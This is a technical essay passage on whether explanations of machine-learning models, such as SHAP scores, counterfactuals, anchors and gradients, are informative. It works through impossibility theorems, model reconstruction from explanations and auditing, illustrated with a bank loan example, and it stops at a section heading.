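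Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raised an older objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. These computer scientists and legal scholars, two of whom also worked on the cards, examined the draft Act, which did not yet contain a right to explanation. They concluded that it required systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but arguably not to provide explanations in the computer scientist's sense. They also argued that a bank and an applicant it refuses have opposing interests. Since many different explanations are valid for the same decision, the bank can pick the one that is hardest to contest. Where society is unwilling to give the deployer that much discretion, they saw no solution except to forbid black-box models.

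Günther and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2026 proposal. They cautiously suggest that cards could help the provider meet Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. The bank could then use the provider's card to write the explanation it must give the applicant under Article 86. European standards bodies are still working out what compliance will involve in practice.

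A card commits the bank to a claim that others can check. If the bank guarantees a loan to everyone with an income of at least $46,000 and a balance of at least $16,000, refusing someone with $48,000 and $17,000 proves the guarantee false. SHAP scores can't be checked this way if the model could be any deep tree, because no decision about someone who differs from the applicant on every feature could contradict the applicant's scores. A card does not remove the conflict of interest, since the bank still chooses which counterfactual and which region to report.

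## Does the result depend on how information is measured?

All of these theorems measure information by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A loan applicant has different questions, such as whether a higher income would help her or whether saving for two years would be worthwhile. A criterion based on such questions might judge the same explanations differently.

### Attributions against a coin

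In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues start by asking how a model's output behaves when feature j of an input x moves by up to δ in either direction. Someone who wants a better score from a model needs to know whether the output rises or falls, while a developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark needs to know only whether the output changes.

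For the developer's question, a test takes the attribution for feature j and returns "flat" or "varies", possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is the probability that it returns "flat" when the model is flat near x, and its sensitivity is the probability that it returns "varies" when the model varies. Both are worst-case probabilities over the class, since the developer doesn't know in advance which kind of model she has. A test that ignores the attribution and returns "varies" with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any test that ignores the attribution.

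Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class contains the piecewise linear functions, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can be guaranteed to do better than the coin:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction, which is the efficiency property of SHAP. It is linear if each feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients when averaged over reference inputs from the population.

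Together, the two properties determine the score of a feature with term g. It is the value of g at x minus the average of g. Near x, the term can therefore do anything, as long as it makes up the required average further away. Suppose the bank's score depends only on income rank u, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and the applicant is at 0.5. Here are three functions the bank might use:

- 0.1 − |u − 0.6|, which rises between ranks 0.4 and 0.6
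- 0.1 − |u − 0.4|, which falls between them
- −max(0, |u − 0.5| − 0.1), which is flat between them

Each function is 0 at the applicant's rank and averages −0.16 over the population, so income's score is +0.16 in every case. A test based on this score cannot distinguish the three functions. If it returns "varies" with probability 0.7, it is right about the rising function 70% of the time and about the flat one 30%.

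None of the three functions is ever steeper than 1, so knowing that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 would not rule any of them out. Yet by the Rademacher criterion, SHAP scores are informative for bounded Lipschitz functions if the sample is large enough, so the two criteria disagree. The applicant has learned that the mean is −0.16, which rules out a score that rises with slope 1 over the whole range, but she still doesn't know whether a slightly higher income would help.

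With gradients, the disagreement is reversed. If a feature's entry in the gradient is not zero, its sign shows whether a small enough increase in that feature would raise or lower the score. How small the increase must be depends on f, so a receiver who knows only that f is differentiable cannot tell whether the answer holds at the distance she cares about. The gradient is uninformative in the theorem of Günther and colleagues for the same reason.

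The theorem about the coin concerns the worst models in a class, and real networks might be easier cases. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including measurements of wine quality and the CIFAR-10 collection of small images. For each network, they computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features and compared the scores with the network's behavior near the input. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity were close to those that coin flips would give. The tests' accuracy did not beat random guessing either, although accuracy can be high even for an uninformative test. If most of the models are flat near x, a test that always answers "flat" is usually right.

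Anyone who can query the model may not need attributions at all. She can change feature j at random within the radius, look at the outputs, and answer "varies" only if they differ. For a model with Lipschitz constant L, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that there is a test based on n queries that never wrongly answers "varies" and detects variation of size ε with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

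With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, each query has a 10% chance of exposing the variation, and 22 queries are enough for a sensitivity of 90%. Smaller variations take many more queries. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the same sensitivity would take about 23,000.

A developer can easily make these queries, but a loan applicant usually can't query the bank's model even once. The guarantee also depends on L, the limit on the slope. Without that limit, all of the variation could lie between the queried values.

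### When some functions are likelier than others

So far we have treated each function as either possible or impossible. Most people would say that a bank's score could jump up and down between $14,000 and $15,000, but probably doesn't. A Gaussian process can represent such beliefs. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

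Let x be the applicant's balance in suitable units, with her present balance at 0. Before she hears anything, she expects f(x) to be 0 on average with a variance of 1, and she thinks the values at two inputs x and y have correlation

exp(−(x − y)² / (2ℓ²)).

This is the squared-exponential kernel. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function changes substantially, and we start with ℓ = 1.

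Learning f(0) reduces the variance of f(s) from 1 to 1 − e^(−s²), which is 0.2212 at s = 0.5. The gradient f′(0) is independent of f(0), has variance 1, and has covariance s·e^(−s²/2) with f(s). Learning the gradient as well therefore reduces the variance by a further s²·e^(−s²), which is 0.1947 at s = 0.5, leaving 0.0265.

Suppose her score is −0.2, the bank lends to anyone who scores 0 or higher, and the gradient is 1.2. From the prediction alone, she would estimate a 35% chance of getting a loan with a balance of 0.5. Knowing the gradient as well would raise her estimate to 98%.

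Measured by Rademacher complexity, this gradient gives no information. Whatever f(0) and f′(0) are, the process can produce functions that come arbitrarily close to any values at any finite set of other inputs. If an S-shaped function maps the scores into the range from −1 to 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after she gets the gradient.

If ℓ is 0.1 instead of 1, the two criteria agree again. The gradient then reduces the variance at 0.5 by only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, though at a distance of 0.05 it reduces the variance exactly as much as it did at 0.5 when ℓ was 1. So a gradient is still informative only if there is a restriction on how fast f changes, but that restriction can be a prior that makes fast changes improbable without excluding them.

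I think this weakens the claim that explanations of complex models are uninformative, at least as people are likely to read it. The theorems show that the explanation makes no finite pattern of decisions impossible, but it should still change the receiver's probabilities if she has reason to think slowly varying functions are more likely than others. An applicant who knows nothing about the bank's model has almost no such reason, but an engineer who has worked with many similar models may have one, depending on which functions training favours.

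A prior is also less reliable than a guarantee. If the applicant assumes ℓ = 1 but the bank's function behaves as if ℓ = 0.1, she will be 98% sure of something that has only a 50% chance of being true.

She could protect herself by giving both length scales equal weight at first. Slopes have a standard deviation of 1 if ℓ = 1 and of 10 if ℓ = 0.1, so a gradient of 1.2 is about five times as likely under the longer scale. Seeing that gradient would make her 83% sure of the longer scale and 90% sure of the loan. A gradient of 12 would have nearly ruled out the longer scale and left her 50% sure of the loan. Here the gradient is itself evidence about how far she can trust it, which it can't be when every function in F counts equally.

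A prior of this kind does not always help with SHAP. In the income example, the applicant is in the middle of the ranking, so reflecting any function about her rank gives another function with the same SHAP score and the opposite slope there. The two functions are equally likely under the squared-exponential kernel, so given her SHAP score, a slightly higher income is as likely to hurt as to help.

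### What an explanation is worth in a decision

Even a large change in probability may not matter to the applicant. Suppose the loan is worth 1 to her and saving up for it costs 0.5. She would not save if her chance of getting the loan were 35%, but she would at 98%, with an expected gain of about 0.48. If saving cost only 0.2, she would save even at 35%, so the gradient would not change her decision.

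Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it adds to the expected utility of the person making a decision. Calculating this requires specifying the possible actions, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a utility for each combination of action and state.

Their first result sounds more drastic than anything in Günther and colleagues. An explanation of any model has no value to an ideal Bayesian agent who already has all the features and the prediction. This is because the agent knows how features, predictions and explanations relate to the state of the world. For a fixed model, the explanation follows from the features and the prediction, so it gives the agent no new information.

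The two results don't conflict, because the agent is uncertain about the world, for instance about whether a patient has a disease, while the loan applicant is uncertain about the model. She can't compute the gradient of the bank's model from her own data and her score, so she may well learn something from being given it.

Real people use features imperfectly, and an explanation might help them use features better. In one example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Guo and colleagues estimate from hospital records and chest X-rays that ideal use of the patient's features would add about 0.12 to the expected utility, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could get without looking at the features. LIME and SHAP explanations add far less than this if the doctor has no other information, and less than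 showing similar patients as examples.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments on people. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps, which highlight the words that most affect the model's prediction, raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar reviews shown as examples raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals of all three overlap. In the second experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations.

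The random heatmaps are awkward for Günther and colleagues' claim that an explanation must be informative to be good. A random heatmap is trivial by their definition because it does not depend on the model, yet it helped, perhaps by making people read more carefully. Informativeness therefore seems unnecessary when the aim is only to improve decisions, though it is still necessary for learning about the model.

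An explanation can also contain more information than its readers use. In a further test, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked which of them an explanation came from. The explanations listed the most important internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate parts. Three features contained almost all the information an ideal agent could have used. Qwen3-14B, a language model simulating human judges, gained only 2 points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five.

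### Informative but misleading

A receiver can also draw a false conclusion from a correct and informative explanation. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a model with two yes-or-no features, each combination of which is equally common:

| x_1 | x_2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
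| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For someone with both features at 1, x_1 = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever x_2 is. Létoffé and colleagues therefore call x_2 irrelevant for this input.

SHAP reverses this, giving the relevant feature, x_1, a score of 0 and attributing the whole change in output to the irrelevant feature, x_2. The mean output is 1 − α. Fixing x_1 at 1 brings the expected output to 1, and fixing x_2 at 1 brings it to 1 + α. Revealing x_1 raises the expected output by α if it comes first and lowers it by α if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. Revealing x_2 adds 2α if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to a score of α.

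One might blame the jumps in the table, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem also occurs for Lipschitz functions and for functions that one can differentiate as often as one likes. An example is

f(x) = 1 + α(1 − x_1)(8x_2 − 6),

with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1), the four averages are the same as in the table, so the scores are again 0 and α. The Lipschitz constant is 10α and the curvature bound β is 8α. With α = 0.1, they are 1 and 0.8, which makes this a slowly varying function by any standard. The gradient at (1, 1) is −0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so here it identifies the relevant feature correctly.

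The SHAP scores follow correctly from their definition, and someone who knows the definition can infer from them that the mean output of f is 1 − α and that fixing x_2 raises the expected output by α more than fixing x_1 does. Many users mistakenly read a score of 0 as "this feature made no difference". A bound on the Lipschitz constant limits which functions are compatible with the scores, but it does not change what the scores mean.

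### Limits on complete explanations

Several recent impossibility theorems resemble the results of Günther and colleagues but concern a different property. Two of them use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. Rao proves that any function with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on some input. If the two agreed on every input, the simpler function's program would also compute the model, so the model could not have the higher complexity.

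Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot go together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if one can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. They use shortness as a stand-in for understandability, because people can only read and remember so much. Apart from terms of logarithmic size, their inequality is

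expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the output given the input.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the correct outputs. If a typical output has a complexity of 10,000 bits given the input, and the model's expected log-perplexity is 2,000 bits, then a completely faithful explanation of the model needs about 8,000 bits, and a model that predicts better would need a longer explanation.

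Both theorems limit how short a full description can be, regardless of what the receiver already knew. But an explanation is informative as long as it tells the receiver something new. A tree with a million leaves may have no short description, but a perfect anchor that describes one leaf is short, true and informative. The bank's linear formula has a very short description, but its gradient is still uninformative to someone who knows only that the formula is differentiable.

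For Lipschitz functions, too, a single counterfactual with its score is informative, even though Rao finds that the complexity of a sufficiently accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Günther and colleagues never asked for a complete description, so these limits neither support nor weaken their conclusion.

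*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful to a single model and stable when the developer retrains it. In its experiments, retraining with a different random seed changed which feature had the highest SHAP score in 68% of 77 public datasets. A ranking that changes in this way may still be informative about the model it was computed from, but it is a poor guide to the bank's next model, which may be the one in use when the applicant reapplies.

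### What if the explanation is only about one decision?

Every criterion that involves other inputs faces the objection that a local explanation is only meant to account for one decision. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation algorithms probe f away from x0 anyway. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the fact that SHAP averages over other people doesn't mean the applicant was asking about them. A better reply is that any reason for a decision implies something about other inputs, since an explanation that didn't could only repeat the decision. For example, if the bank tells the applicant that her low balance counted against her, it implies that she would have scored higher with a larger balance and everything else the same.

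Sometimes, though, a person needs to know the model's output on only one other input. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan asks whether the bank would have lent to a man with an otherwise identical record. A counterfactual that changes only her recorded sex answers the question completely and may be enough to contest the refusal. Yet if the model could be any deep tree, the same counterfactual is uninformative by the Rademacher criterion, because hardly anyone else shares the rest of her record. The objection is therefore right for questions about one specific alternative, and the theorem has no bearing on the value of the answer.

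It is much weaker for the applicant who plans to save for two years, because she has to generalise from the bank's explanation, regardless of why the bank gave it.

An account of one decision can also be informative. The most literal account of a decision tree's output is the list of questions on the applicant's path and her answers. Everybody who gives the same answers reaches the same leaf and gets the same decision, so the list is a perfect anchor. It is informative even if the tree could have any depth, provided that other people can reach that leaf.

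## How much do explanations reveal, and how many are needed?

An explanation counts as informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity by any amount. Suppose a bank scores applicants from −1 to 1 and lends to those who score at least 0. A refused applicant receives a counterfactual that scores 0.2. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L, everyone within 0.2/L of the counterfactual also gets the loan. In the table below, every feature runs from 0 to 1, applicants are uniformly distributed, and the counterfactual is far enough from the edges for the whole ball of radius 0.2/L to fit.

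| L | Radius | Share of people settled, 1 feature | Share of people settled, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A ten-dimensional ball of radius r has a volume of about 2.55 × r¹⁰, so dividing the radius by 20 divides the volume by about ten trillion. With L = 10, if eight billion people applied for the loan, the chance that at least one of them fell inside the ball would be about one in five million.

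The counterfactual also limits the scores of people just outside the ball, but only up to a distance of 0.12, where the score could have dropped from 0.2 to −1. A ball of that radius has a volume of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so R_1 falls by less than two billionths, but the counterfactual is still informative by the definition.

Günther and colleagues raise the same problem for gradients, which are informative for any finite curvature bound β. They ask which values of β still allow explanations that are useful in practice, and leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

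The drop in complexity is one possible measure of how much an explanation reveals, but it depends on the sample size n. For the depth-2 tree discussed earlier, a counterfactual lowered the complexity only for samples of at least three people. The ranking of two explanations could therefore change with n.

### Collecting many explanations

Günther and colleagues remark that if each explanation in a set is uninformative, the whole set is uninformative, no matter how large it is. They present this as a direct extension of their negative results and don't prove it separately.

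The remark is correct for most of those results, because the earlier constructions also work for a million explanations. A deep enough tree can fit a million weak counterfactuals along with any random sample, and a million tiny balls around explained inputs can contain none of the sampled people. If the features are continuous, SHAP scores for a million applicants depend, apart from the mean, only on inputs that together have probability zero.

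It does not hold for every class. Suppose an applicant knows that the bank uses one of four rules, all of which refuse her. Each rule gives a different combination of decisions for two other applicants, Ann and Ben. If Ann and Ben get the same decision, the rule approves all the remaining applicants, and if they get different decisions, it refuses them.

For n = 1 and scores of −1 and +1, the complexity is 1, because the decision for a randomly drawn person could go either way. Now the applicant receives a counterfactual: the bank would have approved her if her record had been the same as Ann's. Ben's decision is still open, so everybody else's is too, and the complexity is still 1. A counterfactual with Ben's record would be just as useless alone. But if she has both, only one rule is left, and the complexity is 0. (For n = 2 the complexity starts at 0.5 instead of 1, but it too changes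 only when she has both.)

The four rules are contrived, but anchors can combine in a similar way even if the model could be any tree. Suppose the applicant receives two anchors for her refusal:

- a box that holds 20% of the population, with precision 0.95
- a smaller box inside it that holds 10% of the population, with precision 0.9

The bank approves 5% of the people in the large box and 10% of the people in the small box inside it. Each group of approvals is 1% of the population, so the bank must refuse everyone in the large box who is outside the small one.

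Each anchor is imperfect, so on its own it is uninformative when trees can have unlimited depth. Together, the two anchors guarantee a refusal for 10% of the population and lower the complexity from 1 to 0.9. The remark is therefore wrong for one of the four kinds of explanation that the paper studies. In practice this guarantee can easily fail, because the usual software only estimates precision. If the true precision of the large box were 0.94, the bank could be approving another 0.2% of the population between the two boxes.

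Even where the remark is correct, it applies equally to plain decisions. A deep decision tree can fit a million past decisions and still decide the next applicant's case either way, so by this criterion those decisions are also uninformative. Yet people routinely train models on such records, and the models often predict new cases well because the functions that occur in practice are not arbitrary. The receiver has to know or assume this in addition to having the data.

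### Rebuilding a network from its gradients

For a restricted class, enough explanations can reveal the entire model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove this for neural networks with one hidden layer of h units, which compute

f(x) = Σ w_i max(A_i · x, 0).

Each unit outputs 0 on one side of a flat boundary and a linear function on the other. The h boundaries cut the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. When x crosses the boundary of unit i, the gradient changes by w_iA_i or by its negative.

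The algorithm finds these jumps by drawing a random line through the input space and repeatedly halving an interval on it until it has two very close points with different gradients. With high probability, only one boundary lies between the points, so the difference between their gradients equals w_iA_i up to sign. After finding all h units this way, the algorithm uses the outputs at 2h more inputs to work out the signs.

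For f(x) = max(x_1, 0) + 2 max(x_2, 0), the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 2) as x_2 rises through 0 with x_1 > 0. The difference is (0, 2), so one unit depends on x_2 alone. That unit could be 2 max(x_2, 0) or 2 max(−x_2, 0), because the slope of both rises by 2 at x_2 = 0. The outputs distinguish them, since at x_2 = 1 the first equals 2 and the second equals 0.

The number of queries grows in proportion to h log(h/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and does not depend on the number of features d. This is close to the best possible, because the network has (d + 1)h parameters and each query returns d + 1 numbers (the gradient and the output), so in general at least h queries are necessary. The proof also requires the vectors A_i to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than features.

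Milli and colleagues have no such guarantee for larger networks, but they trained new networks to match the originals' outputs and gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network rebuilt this way reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These ratios partly reflect the amount of data in each answer, since a gradient for an MNIST image has 784 entries.

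The people rebuilding the model could choose their inputs and query it repeatedly, but a loan applicant gets only one explanation, for her own input.

### Rebuilding a boundary from counterfactuals

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the closest counterfactual, called strong in the theory above. A ball growing outward from the applicant first touches the decision boundary at this point. If the boundary is smooth, the line from the applicant to the point meets it at a right angle, so the counterfactual gives both a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there.

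If the bank approves a convex region with a smooth boundary, n such flat pieces can approximate the region. The share of inputs on which the approximation is wrong shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features. With 3 features, halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals. With 11 it takes 32 times as many, and with 21 it takes 1,024 times as many.

For networks built from units of the form max(u, 0), with any number of layers, the boundary consists of flat pieces but need not be convex. Dissanayake and Dutta lay a grid over the input space and assume that the boundary is straight within each cell. One closest counterfactual per cell is then enough. If the boundary passes through k cells, and each of them contains the closest counterfactual for at least a share v of all inputs, then n random queries recover the whole boundary with probability at least

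1 − k(1 − v)^n.

The shares add up to at most 1, so v cannot exceed 1/k. With k = 1,000, a 95% guarantee takes at least 9,900 queries.

The number k is very large in high dimensions. Suppose there are ten features, the cells have side 0.1, and the boundary is a single flat cut straight across the input space. It passes through a billion cells, and the formula gives about 24 billion queries for the same guarantee. But if the receiver knew the boundary was flat everywhere, one closest counterfactual would determine it.

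Practical software rarely finds the closest counterfactual, so Dissanayake and Dutta also prove a bound that uses Lipschitz constants instead. Suppose a copy gives the same output as the original model at every counterfactual, and every point of the boundary is within δ of a counterfactual. The two outputs then differ by at most (γ + γ′)δ on the boundary, where γ and γ′ are the two models' Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each output can change with distance. The bound applies only on the boundary. With ten features, it takes at least 300 million counterfactuals to have one within 0.1 of every point on a flat boundary.

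The experiments needed far fewer queries. With 400 queries to small networks trained on four real datasets, including census incomes and credit records, the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of the test records. An older method that treated counterfactuals as ordinary training examples reached 89% to 92%. These figures are averages, and many test records presumably lie far from the boundary, where a copy can easily match the original, so they don't measure how reliable the copy is for an applicant near the boundary.

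Dissanayake and Dutta also found that networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant were easier to copy. This creates a conflict for a bank that wants to keep its model secret, because a small Lipschitz constant also makes a single counterfactual reveal more.

### Checking one property

An auditor may not need to learn the whole model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a given feature can ever change the decision. The auditor chooses the inputs, knows what class the model belongs to, and gets truthful answers.

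For a linear classifier, one closest counterfactual is enough to find the relative weights of the features. The step from the input to the counterfactual is parallel to the classifier's weights, so a feature has zero weight exactly when it doesn't change. Under the earlier loan formula, if a 32-year-old has an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, the closest approved input has an income of $54,000, a balance of $12,000 and the same age. Income changes by $4,000 and balance by $8,000, so balance has twice the weight of income. Age doesn't change, so the bank doesn't use it. A weak counterfactual, such as one that only raises the balance to $14,000, would not have shown whether income mattered.

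Anchors are much less useful in the worst case, even if they are perfect. If the classifier's boundary passes through the origin, every positive multiple of an input gets the same decision as the input. An anchor that covers only those multiples is accurate but gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. The number of queries then grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, as it does without explanations. More typical anchors helped in experiments. On the census data, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well.

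For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the applicant's path through the tree as the explanation. The auditor changes one answer on the path, follows the new branch, and continues until the feature appears. In the worst case the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes, but the average was much lower. A depth-15 tree for the census data had 1,158 nodes, and the auditor found the feature "gender" after 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. For a tree of the same depth trained on credit defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

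The method assumes that any feature on a path affects the decision. This is not quite right, because a tree can split on gender and then give both branches the same decision.

### Checking explanations without trusting the bank

All of these counts assume that the bank answers truthfully. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg drop that assumption and no longer let the auditor choose the inputs. The auditor sees only a random sample of people, with the bank's decision and explanation for each, as a consumer group might if its members pooled their letters from the bank.

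In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor's region is its box, and its classifier gives everyone in the box the same decision. A gradient implies a small ball around the person and a linear classifier. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because it has no obvious region. The auditor has to estimate how many people received an explanation whose classifier disagrees with the model on more than a tolerated share of its region.

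To check a person's explanation, the auditor needs to see other people in the same region. If the region has probability λ, about nλ of n sampled people fall into it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ is both necessary and sufficient, where λ is now the probability of the smallest region.

The proof of the lower bound resembles the argument about imperfect anchors. It divides the input space into boxes, assigns each box a single claimed decision, and then scatters exceptions at random among many tiny sub-boxes. The exceptions follow one of two patterns with different error rates, and the auditor can't distinguish the patterns until enough sampled people fall into the same box. The proof allows the model to be as complicated as necessary. An auditor who knew the model was linear could rule out such scattered exceptions immediately.

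Small regions are hard to avoid in high dimensions, because halving the radius of a d-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2^d. As calculated earlier, only about one in ten million people are within 0.1 of an applicant on each of ten features, so the auditor would need a sample of about ten million to expect a single neighbour. Outsiders would need similarly large samples to check the regions on an explanation card if they can check them only against the bank's actual decisions.

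An explanation cannot always cover a larger region and stay accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, and the model decides differently for the middle sphere than for the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That is one person in 19,683 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20. In a ball large enough to cover more people, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them.

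An auditor who can choose inputs avoids most of the difficulty. By querying the model at 738 random points inside an anchor's box, the auditor can estimate the anchor's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the box is. This follows from a standard bound, which Yadav and colleagues use for the same purpose. But Yadav and colleagues note that if the bank is likely to lie, checking anchors takes more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing the feature directly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could establish trust.

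A true explanation can still be selective. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that auditors can rarely tell when a provider has picked a convenient counterfactual, even with full access to the explanation procedure, because so many valid counterfactuals exist.

### How many queries one explanation takes

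The provider also needs queries, to compute the explanation in the first place. LIME and KernelSHAP, the standard way of estimating SHAP scores for an arbitrary model, replace random groups of features with baseline values and record how the output changes. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as communication over a noisy channel. The message is which k of the d features matter, and identifying them takes

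log₂ (d choose k)

bits if every set of k features is equally likely. Picking 5 features out of 100 takes 26.2 bits. If each query supplies at most half a bit, fewer than 53 queries can't be enough.

Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if identifying the features requires more bits per query than the channel can supply, the probability of getting them wrong approaches 1 as the number of queries and the size of the message grow together. This holds for every way of choosing the queries and analysing the results. Below the limit, a method that picks the most likely set of features succeeds. In their experiments, regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP still failed at some query budgets that would have been enough for the best method.

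This limit may explain why explanations of images can get worse when the software cuts the picture into finer segments. Finding the 5 important segments takes 21.0 bits if the picture has 50 segments and 31.2 bits if it has 200, but the number of queries may stay the same.

How much information a query can supply depends on the noise. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so the "noise" is mainly the part of the output that a sum of separate feature effects can't reproduce. Karakaya and Ercetin model this part as random Gaussian noise, which they say gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. A query budget calculated this way may therefore be higher than a better method would need, and it doesn't prove that a smaller budget must fail for a particular model.

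## Are trained networks and forests as flexible as the theorems assume?

The strongest negative results require an interpolating class, one that can match any set of labels on a sample of any size. No single network architecture is such a class, because it has a fixed number of weights and can't match every set of labels once the sample is large enough. Knowing the architecture therefore restricts the possible models, much as knowing the depth of a tree does. Whether this helps depends on how large a sample the network can fit with arbitrary labels, and on which functions training tends to produce.

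### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of images showing ten kinds of object, with a random one. They trained standard image networks on this data with the usual settings. Since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, one would expect training to fail.

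An Inception network with 1.6 million weights, trained on random labels, got all of them right, and a much simpler network with one hidden layer got 99.3% of them. Both did about as well as guessing on new images, whereas the same Inception network reached 86% to 89% accuracy when trained on the true labels. Replacing the pictures with random pixels did not prevent memorisation. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

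As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is almost a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity, which must be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks at these sample sizes. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n data points with d features. One way is to project the points onto a line so that no two coincide, and give each point a hidden unit that is zero for all the points before it. Going from left to right, one can then set each unit's output weight to correct its own point's score without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the experiment.

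*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment is evidence that training reaches more than a small, simple part of what an architecture can represent. If the reachable part were simple, training on random labels would have left many errors, but the ordinary training algorithm found functions that fitted nearly all the labels.

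### Flexible before and after the explanation

The random-label experiments show that a class is flexible before the receiver gets an explanation. For the explanation to be uninformative, the class has to stay just as flexible afterwards, which does not follow automatically. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the functions sin(αx), which have only one parameter but infinite capacity. Suppose the receiver knows that f is one of these and learns f(1). Infinitely many values of α remain, and for almost any sample, some of them come arbitrarily close to any labels, so the complexity is 1. But the gradient at 1 is α cos α, which lets her calculate

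α² = f′(1)² / (1 − f(1)²),

unless f(1) is exactly 1 or −1. The sign of α follows as well. Only one function is left, and the complexity falls from 1 to 0.

By contrast, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of units that compute max(u, 0) can have any gradient at the applicant's input x0 without changing any sampled score, at least if it has eight spare units and its weights can be of any size. Four such units can add a narrow zigzag to the score that is zero outside a thin slab through x0 and zero at x0 itself, but can have any slope there. If a sampled person lies in the middle of the slab, two zigzags in different directions can replace the original one. For a network with thousands of hidden units, learning the gradient therefore reduces flexibility by at most as much as removing eight of them.

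SHAP scores also depend on the mean, which a network of fixed size can't adjust freely for every sample. The averaging argument for shallow trees therefore extends to any fixed architecture with finite capacity and bounded scores, apart from the same extreme cases. SHAP is formally informative for such a network if the sample size n is large enough, but n must be more than the network can memorise. For the Inception network, that means more than 50,000 people.

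### Forests memorise too

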